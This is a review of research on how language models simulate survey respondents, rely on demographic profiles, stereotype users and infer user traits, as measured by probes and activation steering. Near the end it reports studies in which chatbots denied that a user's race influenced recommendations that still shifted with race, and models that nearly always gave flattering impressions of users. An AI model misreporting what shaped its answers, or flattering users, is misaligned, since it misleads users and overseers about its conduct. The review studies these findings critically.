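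A user model that always predicts the majority answer is wrong every time a person disagrees with most people. On those questions, VISTA was right 41% of the time and Llama with the answers in its prompt 16%. Using the person's own profile instead of the average profile raised VISTA's accuracy on them by 6.4 points, with no significant change on the other questions. A system could therefore be less accurate overall than the majority method and still be more useful to someone with unusual views.

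### Digital twins and people's consistency with themselves

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that has read a lot about one real person and answers new questions as that person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. They held back 88 questions, from experiments on biases in judgment and a study of product prices, and gave GPT-4.1 mini each person's answers to the rest.

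On yes-no questions, a twin scored 100% for matching the person's answer and 0% otherwise. On scales, closer guesses scored higher. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, guessing 6 when the person said 5 scored 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random answers. When the same people answered the questions again a few weeks later, their new answers scored 81.7% against their earlier ones.

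Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1.0 means the model matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. The twins scored 0.88, while random answers would score 0.72. The twins covered only 56% of the distance between random answers and people's own consistency.

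People's consistency limits any predictor, but the limit is higher than the retest score. Suppose someone has a stable 90% chance of saying yes to a question. The chance that two of their answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. But an observer who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time, because the observer's guess doesn't vary as the person's second answer does. If all inconsistency were of this kind, a model could reach 90% on yes-no questions with a retest score of 82%. Dividing a model's accuracy by the retest score would then make the model look closer to the limit than it is.

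The World Values Survey data don't include a second interview with the same people, so nobody knows the accuracy limit for Jiang's test. The trained Llama model reached 74.7%, so the limit is at least that high.

Some of the twins' errors seem to have occurred because the models answered like well-informed, careful choosers, and had little to do with inconsistency. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that was half as likely to kill them as the flu it prevented, but only 4% of twins did. Almost all the twins also gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations. The models had answered in much the same way when predicting people's choices between gambles.

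### When 500 answers add almost nothing

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 answered as each person's "digital twin", and the researchers varied how much information about the person it received. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether the model can predict who will score higher than whom.

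| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers, including demographics | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full set of answers improved the correlation but did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Peng and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while one given all their answers might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

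Peng and colleagues explain the twins' poor results in Bayesian terms. They treat the model's default answers as a prior that the person's own answers should have shifted further. As evidence, they note that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. But the best guesses should vary less than people's real answers, as in the student traveller example. With a correlation of only 0.2, the guesses should have a fifth of the real answers' spread. The researchers propose matching the human spread as a benchmark for progress, but if a twin did so without more information about each person, its guesses would be too extreme.

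They also found that twins given all the answers were closer to twins given only demographics (0.13 apart on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people (0.25 apart). They conclude that the twins relied too heavily on demographics, which is possible, but even a very good prediction may be closer to another prediction than to what a person happens to say. The 0.13 gap also shows that the extra answers changed the model's guesses, although some of the gap was random variation in its output. The changes didn't bring the guesses much closer to the truth, which suggests that the model misread some of the evidence rather than simply ignoring it.

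The evidence of a bad prior is clearer. On a typical outcome, the twins' average answer differed from people's average by 0.35 standard deviations, so the twins had many of their errors in common. Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

Interviews may be a better basis for simulations than questionnaires. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated more than 1,000 Americans using two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. Peng and colleagues object that outsiders can't examine the data or tell how much the interviews overlapped with the survey, though the study's supplement describes a screen for such overlap.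 Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure by giving the usual answer to statements that nearly everyone accepts or rejects.

### Newer models

Newer models did not solve the problem in Peng's study. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on the earlier survey. The ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still had the best overall results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.23.

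*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had a low average error because they guessed near the population average, where most people score. Tests of people with unusually high or low scores are therefore more revealing. GPT-4 showed the best evidence of predicting individuals, but only for some traits.

In the most recent test, in September 2026, researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found that the predictions varied much less than the respondents' real answers. As with Peng's twins, the narrower spread alone doesn't show that the individual predictions were bad.

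### Whether to keep the answers or a summary

Studies disagree about how much accuracy drops when a model reads a summary of a person's answers instead of the full answers. In Toubia's test, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%. Peng and colleagues found almost no loss with a summary a tenth as long, and *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarising Park's interviews barely reduced accuracy either.

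The summary's contents may explain some of the difference. Peng's version replaced 44 personality answers with five scores and showed how each compared with other people's. Those comparisons give the model some of the knowledge about the population that GPT-4o lacked in Jiang's test. For example, a conscientiousness score of 3.9 out of 5 was about average for the people in Toubia's survey, though it sounds high.

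## Tests of what a demographic label adds and takes away

An assistant may know a user's age, education or country before it has seen the user choose anything. In the tests on the World Values Survey, a few such facts helped GPT-4o about as much as 50 of the person's own answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment by Stereotyping* that this help has a drawback, because demographic facts raise a model's average accuracy by making it treat each person as a typical member of a group.

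### Measuring accuracy and the pull towards the group

The researchers took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 topics. Seven models answered the questions for each person in three conditions: with no information about the person, with a demographic profile, and with a conversation about careers or investments instead of the profile. One profile describes a 57-year-old working-class clerk in Serbia. In the matching conversation, he mentions his age and job while asking which short course would raise his pay fastest.

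To measure accuracy, Zhong and colleagues correlated a model's 55 answers for each person with that person's real answers, then averaged across people. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together. If someone answered 2, 5 and 8 to three questions and the model guessed 3, 6 and 9, the correlation would be 1, even though every guess was one point too high.

The homogenization rate is the share of people whose simulated answers are closer to the centre of their group than their real answers are. The centre is the group's median answer to each question. Suppose the median is 5 on each of two questions with ten-point scales, and one member answered 8 and 1. Those answers are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the centre. If the model guessed 6 and 4, its answers would be √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, points away, so this person would count towards the rate. The researchers calculated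 the rate for groups based on each of six attributes, such as age and education, and averaged the results.

The human baseline used answers from another member of the same group in place of the model's. The other person was closer to the centre about 50% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue (average of two topics) | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, dialogue |
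|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

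Profiles raised accuracy in five of the seven models. GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 0.584 to 0.613, but the profiles pulled its predictions for 80.8% of people towards their group's centre. With a conversation instead of a profile, that figure fell to 32.4%. The larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models' predictions were pulled towards the centre for more people than the smaller models' were.

As with the correlations in Park's interview study, a model can score well on this measure just by giving the usual answers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 when given no information about the person.

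### Why a good guess also sits near the centre

When a model has only a demographic profile, its best guess is close to the group average, as it was for the student traveller who had not yet booked anything. An observer who answered with the group's centre for every member would have a homogenization rate of essentially 100%. With six facts about each person, the best guess would differ a little from the centre of any one group, but would still be nearer to that centre than most people's real answers are.

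The human baseline of 50% is the wrong target. Two randomly chosen members of a group are equally likely to be the one nearer the centre, however varied the group is. A model would match the baseline if it answered for one person by copying another member at random. That would double its average squared error compared with guessing the group mean, because the copied person's own deviation from the mean would add to the error.

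The rate can also count a good guess as a failure. Suppose the model had guessed 7 and 2 for the person who answered 8 and 1. Each guess would be off by only one point, but the pair would be 3.6 points from the centre instead of 5, so this person would still count as homogenized.

Zhong and colleagues checked that the pull was demographic by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. In five models, including GPT-5.1, the pull towards the real groups was significantly stronger than the pull towards the shuffled ones for all six attributes. This confirms that the models used the profiles, but an ideal observer would pass the same test. The test also doesn't measure how much of the 80.8% depends on demographics, because shuffled groups all have centres near the overall average, and a cautious model's answers will often be close to that average too.

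### What the conversations added

The survey respondents never had these conversations. GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile, so the text contained no further evidence about what the real person valued. The fall from 80.8% to 32.4% therefore doesn't show that conversation helps a model distinguish an individual from their demographic group, although the researchers interpret it that way.

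Accuracy did not improve either. GPT-5.1 scored 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, down from 0.584 with no information. Its answers had moved away from the group's centre without moving closer to the person, which random errors can also cause.

The answers could be erratic. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had to guess how much confidence the Serbian clerk had in elections. Given his profile, it chose the third of four options, explaining that it knew too little to say. After each conversation it chose "a great deal", although after the investment conversation it explained that it would rate his confidence as "None at all".

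Homogenization fell in longer conversations, at least for some models. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 80.5% after three turns of the career conversation and 23.6% after five. Between those points the user added few demographic details but wrote many more words, 172 on average compared with 94. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the accumulated personal detail overrode the group label. That is plausible, but GPT-5 had invented the detail, so it described a fictional person. Qwen2.5 72B's rate hardly changed, from 73.7% after three turns to 72.9% after five.

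The researchers also used 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models, so this test avoids the problem of the invented user. Three of the four models they tested gave answers significantly further from the group centres when they read the conversation instead of a profile. However, the comparison measured only distance from the centre, which can't show whether the answers were closer to what the person believed.

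In a small further experiment, the researchers did give GPT-5.1 real evidence about the individual. They added statements to the profile based on the person's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. The researchers see this as a warning that an assistant's memory could deepen stereotyping, but they call the result preliminary. A guess that stops slightly short of the person's real answers also counts as homogenized, so the rise does not show that the guesses got worse.

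### Errors that a sound guess would not make

Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 0.599 to 0.550 when it received a profile, and it still pulled 69.4% of people towards the centre. The model evidently misused the profile, since an ideal observer can ignore extra information and so should not become less accurate on average. It is less clear that the model was stereotyping by group, because its pull was statistically significant for only three of the six attributes. It may partly have been giving bland answers.

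Exaggerated differences between groups are better evidence of stereotyping, because an observer who knew the true group averages would keep them as far apart as they really are. Zhong and colleagues divided the distance between each model's simulated groups by the distance between the real ones, so a ratio above 1 means the model exaggerated the differences. The ratio was 1.77 for QwQ-32B, about 1.4 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen2.5 models, and 1.03 for Llama 3.1 70B.

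GPT-5.1's ratio was 0.95, so it did not exaggerate group differences overall, and the profile made it more accurate. It therefore behaved much as a reasonable observer should when given only a profile, despite having one of the highest homogenization rates.

Exaggeration can be far larger on particular questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured the share of variation in people's answers that their political views explain. For Americans' confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5% among real people and as high as 67% in simulations. Some of this can come from asking a model for a single answer. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, the best single guess is "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second, which turns a difference of 10 points into one of 100. A model that gives probabilities can avoid this by answering 55% and 45%. Yet the models also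 exaggerated when they gave probabilities, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated about as much as when it gave single answers.

### Stereotypes about inkblots

Surveys ask about religion, politics and other matters on which groups differ. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, chose a subject on which they expected little difference. They showed 300 people inkblots and abstract paintings and asked which objects, concepts and feeling came to mind. Other participants, 300 for each pair of groups, guessed what members of the two groups would say. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did the same guessing task.

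The researchers then gave a language model sets of these words and asked which group each set came from. A score of 50% would mean the model could not tell the groups apart. The table shows the results when GPT-4o mini did the sorting.

| Groups | People's own associations | People's guesses about the groups | GPT-4o mini's guesses about the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 90.4% |
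| Men and women | 53.8% | 74.8% | 84.9% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 99.9% |
| City and country people | 50.8% | 74.9% | 95.4% |
| Morning and night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 97.0% |

People exaggerated the differences between groups, and GPT-4o mini exaggerated them much more. The "ideal observer" defence doesn't justify this, because if Republicans and Democrats see much the same things in an inkblot, the best guesses for the two groups should also be much the same.

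Two features of the experiment probably inflated the scores, though. The instructions falsely told everyone, including the models, that research had found significant differences between the groups. A language model also did the sorting, and it may recognise another model's stereotypes more easily than real differences that no stereotype describes. GPT-4o mini's guesses about Republicans and Democrats still scored 83.8% when Llama did the sorting, so the high scores can't be entirely due to one model recognising its own stereotypes.

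To test whether evidence about the individual would help, Zhao and colleagues also showed GPT-4o mini one person's associations with three images and asked it to predict that person's response to a fourth. The predictions were more varied than when the model was given only the person's group, and there was little difference between groups. The predictions were still more alike than real people's associations.

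The prompt for this test left out the person's group, so the test can't show whether the person's own answers would displace a stereotype. We would also expect greater uniformity from best guesses. The analysis compared how varied the predictions were, not how often they matched what the person said about the fourth image, so we can't tell whether the model had learned anything useful about the individual.

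### When the label and the person's answers disagree

A more direct test is to keep the person's own answers the same and change the label. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) did this in *Necessary for What?*, using two surveys of Americans, one about economic inequality and the other about national identity. They gave models eight of a person's answers and asked them to predict that person's answer to another question. Some prompts also contained the person's real profile of 15 demographic facts, while others contained a randomly chosen person's profile. The main comparison covered eleven models with published weights, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

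Once a model had seen the eight answers, the right profile improved its individual predictions only slightly, reducing the typical model's error score by 3% on the inequality survey and 1% on the other.

Swapping the profiles had a much larger effect on the predicted differences between groups. In reality, people with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the typical model predicted a 51-point gap between people whose prompts showed those two incomes, but only a 2-point gap between people who actually had them.

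Across the inequality survey, the label again influenced the models' predictions even when they had the eight answers. The survey had 1,281 clear differences between groups. The typical model reproduced 36% of these differences when Wang and colleagues grouped its predictions by the profile in the prompt, and 12% when they grouped them by the person's real characteristics.

Following the label is partly reasonable, because an ideal observer would also take it seriously and have no way of knowing that it is false. To see how much the answers should have counted, the researchers trained a conventional statistical program on other people's responses and gave it the same swapped profiles. It also followed the labels, but on the inequality survey it recovered 27% of the real group differences, more than twice as much as the typical language model. On the national identity survey it recovered only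 slightly more, 15% compared with 12%. So on at least one survey, the language models got less out of the person's answers than they could have. They may have given those answers too little weight, or they may not have known what the answers implied about the new question.

### Differences that shrink or reverse

Even with the right profile, the typical model in this study made groups look too similar, with differences about a fifth of the real size. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, by contrast, the strongest model's typical gaps were 2.3 times the real size on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

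Differences in method probably explain part of the contradiction. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, which avoids the exaggeration that comes from single guesses. Their profiles also left out party and political views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* included these for Americans, and they produced some of its most extreme results. A model can therefore exaggerate some differences and shrink others. Pew Research Center, which has run its own experiments, likewise reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

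Results also depended on the subject of the question. With the right profile, the typical model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical program reproduced 92% and 77%. A profile that mentions income is a good guide to savings, but the models were poor at inferring from any profile what someone thought the government should do.

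About one in nine of the differences the models did produce pointed the wrong way. In the survey, for instance, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that simulations of Korean citizens got the direction of group differences right no more often than chance. They matched the real survey in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

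When a model reverses a real difference between groups, that points to an inaccurate prior about what their members think, because an accurate prior could not make the reversed difference the best guess.

The weight a model gives a label can also depend on where the label appears in the prompt, which should not matter. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that putting people's party identification first in a formal, survey-style prompt improved the match with individuals' answers on one question in all three models tested. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the gain came from the position alone.

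### Demographic personas outside questionnaires

Assistants give advice and draft replies far more often than they fill in surveys for their users, so it matters whether a model's picture of a group carries over to ordinary conversation. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology* by telling seven models to adopt eight personas based on age, sex, education and politics, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. The researchers compared how each persona changed the model's values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey.

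The first test used two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire. Eight personas and ten values gave 80 changes to compare with the real differences between groups. On the longer version, 62 of the 80 changes went in the same direction as the real difference, and on the shorter version 55 did. But the changes were about three times as large as the real differences.

Song and colleagues then used 104 real queries, including requests to chatbots and letters to an advice column, each with several possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and answered a values questionnaire, which linked certain replies to certain values. The researchers measured how probable each persona made the replies linked to each value. Of the 80 changes in probability, 40 matched the direction of the real group differences, the number expected by chance.

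They also compared the pattern of changes across the ten values with the real differences between groups, using a score of 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite pattern. The average was −0.03. The score was −0.68 for right-wing personas and 0.65 for left-wing ones, and men and women showed a similar split. The real differences for such opposing groups run in roughly opposite directions, so these scores suggest that the models changed in much the same way whichever persona they had.

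The questionnaires may be easier because what they measure is obvious. When the researchers asked models which value a questionnaire item was about, the models usually identified it, but they did little better than chance with the queries and replies. A model that has learned the stereotype "older people value tradition" can apply it to a statement about tradition, but may not identify tradition as relevant to a dilemma about a family visit.

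The result for ordinary conversation is less certain than the one for questionnaires. As written, the scoring formula counts a reply towards a value if the two are strongly linked in either direction. Both the replies that people with the value tend to favour and those they tend to reject would then raise the score, which could hide a sensible change. The human comparison also came from a survey, since nobody had measured how older or right-wing people would answer the 104 queries.

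Earlier work found that giving a model a persona sometimes changes its answers very little. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024), seven models answered moral and value questionnaires as 200 different people and largely kept their default pattern of answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that adding demographic details to a prompt did not consistently improve overall accuracy, although it made predictions better for some groups and worse for others. An assistant told that a user is 70 and conservative may therefore fill in a questionnaire convincingly as an older conservative without giving advice that such a person would find any more useful.

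## Evidence that models guess who the user is from conversation

Users rarely tell an assistant which groups they belong to, but a user who talks about sewing patterns may still get answers meant for a woman. If stereotyping is the cause, the model has guessed that the user is a woman, inferred from this what she cares about, and changed its answer to match. Each step needs its own evidence, because a model could guess a user's sex without using the guess, or change its answer just because the conversation was about sewing.

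### How a probe reads a user attribute

A language model converts text into activations, long lists of numbers that it recalculates at each of its layers. A probe multiplies every number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(user has the attribute) = 1 / [1 + exp(−s)], where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the activations and the w's are the weights. With only two activations, 2 and −1, and weights of 1.5 and 0.5, s is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the probability is 92%.

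In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes like this on a Llama 2 chat model whose lists contain 5,120 numbers. To get conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, they had language models write them while playing each type of user. After each conversation, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the activations at that point. They then trained the probes to predict the labels from these activations. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

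As in the flight experiments, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Here, the model may not have made a guess before the researchers added a sentence asking for one. The "male" users probably talked about whatever a language model expects men to talk about, so the probes might do much worse with real men.

### Stereotyped topics and stated identities

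In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used templates to control what each user revealed. They built 14,000 conversations and tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The user begins with an introduction that either states an identity, such as being 16 years old, or reveals nothing. Six more messages each mention a food, drink, hobby or character trait. These are neutral in some conversations, such as bread or water, and stereotypically associated with a group in others, such as miso soup with Asian people or beer with men.

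The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, so a probe could not have learned from its training examples that miso soup suggests an Asian user. If a probe labels someone who likes miso soup as Asian, the model's activations must resemble those for a user who said they were Asian.

Gemma's probe labelled users Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and 98.8% of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the shares were zero and 24.6%.

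The 98.8% is the share of conversations that received the label, not the probability Gemma assigned to the user being Asian. Leaning toward that label may also be reasonable. Suppose 6% of users are Asian, and each of six topics is twice as common among them as among other users. If the topics are independent clues, the probability rises to about 80%. But people who like miso soup often like other Japanese food, whatever their background, so the clues may overlap. If the six topics together count as only one clue, the probability is 11%.

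In neutral conversations, the probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards labelling users as children, although nothing in the text suggested it. A probe that works perfectly on introductions can evidently misclassify users later in a conversation.

When non-binary or white users talked about another group's stereotyped topics, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one, even though hobbies should make almost no difference once a user has stated their identity. The same happened to users of other races who had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama's probe mostly predicted the stated identity, but it still got the gender wrong up to 38.6% of the time.

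Forgetting could explain some of these errors, since by the end of neutral conversations, Gemma gave the user's stated gender the highest probability only 69% of the time. But stereotyped topics made the errors significantly more common, so forgetting can't explain all of them. This is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the 98.8% figure, because the user had already told the model their gender.

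The models rarely revealed these guesses when asked directly. If a user who had stated no identity asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect questions sometimes revealed the guess. When asked for a story about a festival from "my culture" after stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. That request requires a guess about the user's culture, so the story doesn't show that the guess would affect an ordinary recommendation.

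### Changing the guess

Researchers can check whether a model uses what a probe finds by editing the model's activations, a technique called steering, as they did in the flight experiments. Here, they multiply the probe's weights by a chosen number and add the result to the activations while the model writes its answer.

Chen and colleagues steered Llama to answer as if the user were one of two opposite kinds, such as rich or poor, and asked GPT-4 to tell which answer was for which. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of 30 questions for each attribute, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. A model adjusting only for a preference for low prices would have put the cheaper flight first without denying that the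 other existed.

The probes that steered best were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model relies on the information the probe detects. Steering is also limited as evidence, because researchers may push the model's activations further in a chosen direction than any real conversation would. When Neplenbroek and colleagues pushed too hard, the model's answers contained only the name of the group.

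The researchers largely undid the effect of the stereotyped topics by steering the models moderately towards the identity the user had stated. At the end of the conversation, the models gave the stated group the highest probability more than 77% of the time, and always for many groups. When the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information". This generally failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It was therefore easier to correct a wrong guess than to stop the models from guessing, but the correction relied on a stated identity, which most users never give.

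Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows the chatbot's current guesses about the user next to the conversation, with a percentage for each, and lets users correct them. The 19 people who tried it, mostly students and researchers, generally liked seeing the guesses and felt more in control.

### What models answer about their users

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Holmov, Huang and colleagues start from a model's own answers instead of labels chosen by researchers. They show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income and political orientation. They treat the probabilities it gives to the options as its beliefs about the user.

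The method compresses the model's activations into 128 numbers and passes them to a copy of the model that has no access to the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the copy answers the questions as the original did. The 128 numbers are the copy's only source of information about the user, so they must contain whatever it needs to reproduce the answers.

Probes could read the beliefs from these numbers almost as well as from the full activations. Changing the numbers also steered the model much better. In Llama 3.1 8B, it switched 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for a similar change to the full activations and 13% for a random change. Steering could also change the model's writing, such as who the main character of a story was.

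Most of the pattern in the 128 numbers was the same for every user. In all three models tested, the average corresponded to a middle-income European man with no strong politics, though the models assigned low confidence to most of these traits. This default resembles a prior, which the conversation then adjusts. Holmov and colleagues think the default probably reflects the real chatbot conversations they used.

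The questions about attributes such as gender and income had no "can't tell" option, so a model that would normally infer nothing still had to divide its probability among the groups. Some of these beliefs may therefore exist only because the researchers asked.

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on stated identities and scored them from 0 to 1, where 1 means every label is right. These probes scored at least 0.98 on further stated identities but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the models' beliefs in natural text. Probes trained on natural text scored about 0.7 on those beliefs. The 98.8% from templated conversations may therefore be a poor estimate of how often models make such guesses in ordinary use.

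All of these models are fairly small. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that translates activations into ordinary language, and applies it to models including Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions sometimes mention traits of the user, such as gender. However, the method's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the activations represent.

### Impressions of the writer

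A model could also judge a user without guessing which group they belong to. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied judgments of warmth and competence, which people make quickly about strangers. They asked three small models to write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained probes to recover the traits.

When a user asked "What is your impression of me?", the models' answers matched the intended trait only 48% to 57% of the time, because they nearly always gave the flattering answer. The probes were right about 75% to 90% of the time. As with race, a model's answers are a poor guide to what its activations contain.

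The researchers then applied the probes to the first messages of 2,000 real conversations. Users whom the probes rated warmer and more competent got better answers, as scored by a larger model. Users rated less competent got answers with more hedging. These are only correlations, and the analysis controlled for little besides length. For example, a vague question may make its writer seem less competent and is also harder to answer well.

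The probes gave texts in African American Language, a variety of English, lower scores for competence and slightly lower scores for warmth than matching texts in the English typical of white Americans. Because the texts were matched, a difference in topic is unlikely to explain the gap. The probes may be responding to informal language in general, since the models had given their "incompetent" users slang and misspellings. That would still put people who write this way at a disadvantage.

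### Guesses from real conversations

Even when researchers can read a model's guess about the user, the guess may be wrong. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) compared models' guesses with what real people had reported about themselves. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large model from 2026, almost 7,500 conversations from the PRISM collection and asked it to identify each user's age, gender, education and four other attributes.

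Kimi beat the simple strategy of always naming the most common group on only two of the seven attributes, gender (59 points out of 100, compared with 50) and English proficiency (70, compared with 59). On education, Kimi scored 33 and the simple strategy scored 60. The researchers turned off Kimi's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so it might do better with reasoning on. Probes on two smaller models usually did slightly better than guessing.

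The two kinds of study are compatible because templated users mention a stereotyped item in every message, while most real conversations contain few such clues. Models can draw unwarranted conclusions when the clues are strong, yet infer little about most users from one conversation.

### From the group to the person's values

A model that correctly guesses a user is Hispanic must still infer something about what the user wants from that guess before it can stereotype their values. In the persona experiments, models that were told the group outright made this kind of inference and exaggerated the differences between groups. There is much less evidence that models do the same with a group they have only guessed.

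The closest evidence comes from Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for help choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning something people associate with a racial group, such as a particular sport or charity.

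The chatbots' explanations differed between groups even when the only hint was dialect. All the students expressed the same worry about cost, but the answers emphasized part-time work more for Black users and lenient admissions more for Hispanic users. When users stated their race, the chatbots wrote more about "traditional" and "tight-knit" communities to Hispanic and Asian users, and more about politically progressive areas to Black users.

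Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the models attribute different values to different groups. That is plausible, but these words describe places, not users. A chatbot that recommends different neighbourhoods to two users will describe them differently even if it attributes the same values to both users. The researchers also searched for the words that differed most between groups, which would turn up some differences by chance.

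In Holmov's steering experiments, changing one of the model's beliefs about the user changed its other beliefs 37% of the time on average. The model may have inferred some of these other traits from the user's group, such as politics from income, but editing the activations could also have disturbed unrelated beliefs. A better test would give a model a cue such as dialect, ask it how much the user values tradition or security, and then check whether steering its guess about the user's group changes the answer.

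### Recommendations that change with the user

The evidence that answers change is much stronger. Kantharuban and colleagues used government statistics to find what share of the students at each recommended university, or residents of each recommended neighbourhood, belonged to the user's racial group. That share rose sharply when the user stated a race other than white. It rose less, but consistently, when the user mentioned something associated with that race, such as a sport or charity. Dialect had small effects that were only sometimes statistically significant.

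The researchers then asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users.

| Model | Request gave no sign of race | Race revealed, model denied using it | Race revealed, model admitted using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
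| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

The models' answers about whether they had used race were partly informative, since the recommendations shifted much more when the answer was yes. But when the answer was no, the recommendations still differed from those given to users who had revealed nothing, so a user who asks the chatbot whether it has stereotyped them can't rely on a "no".

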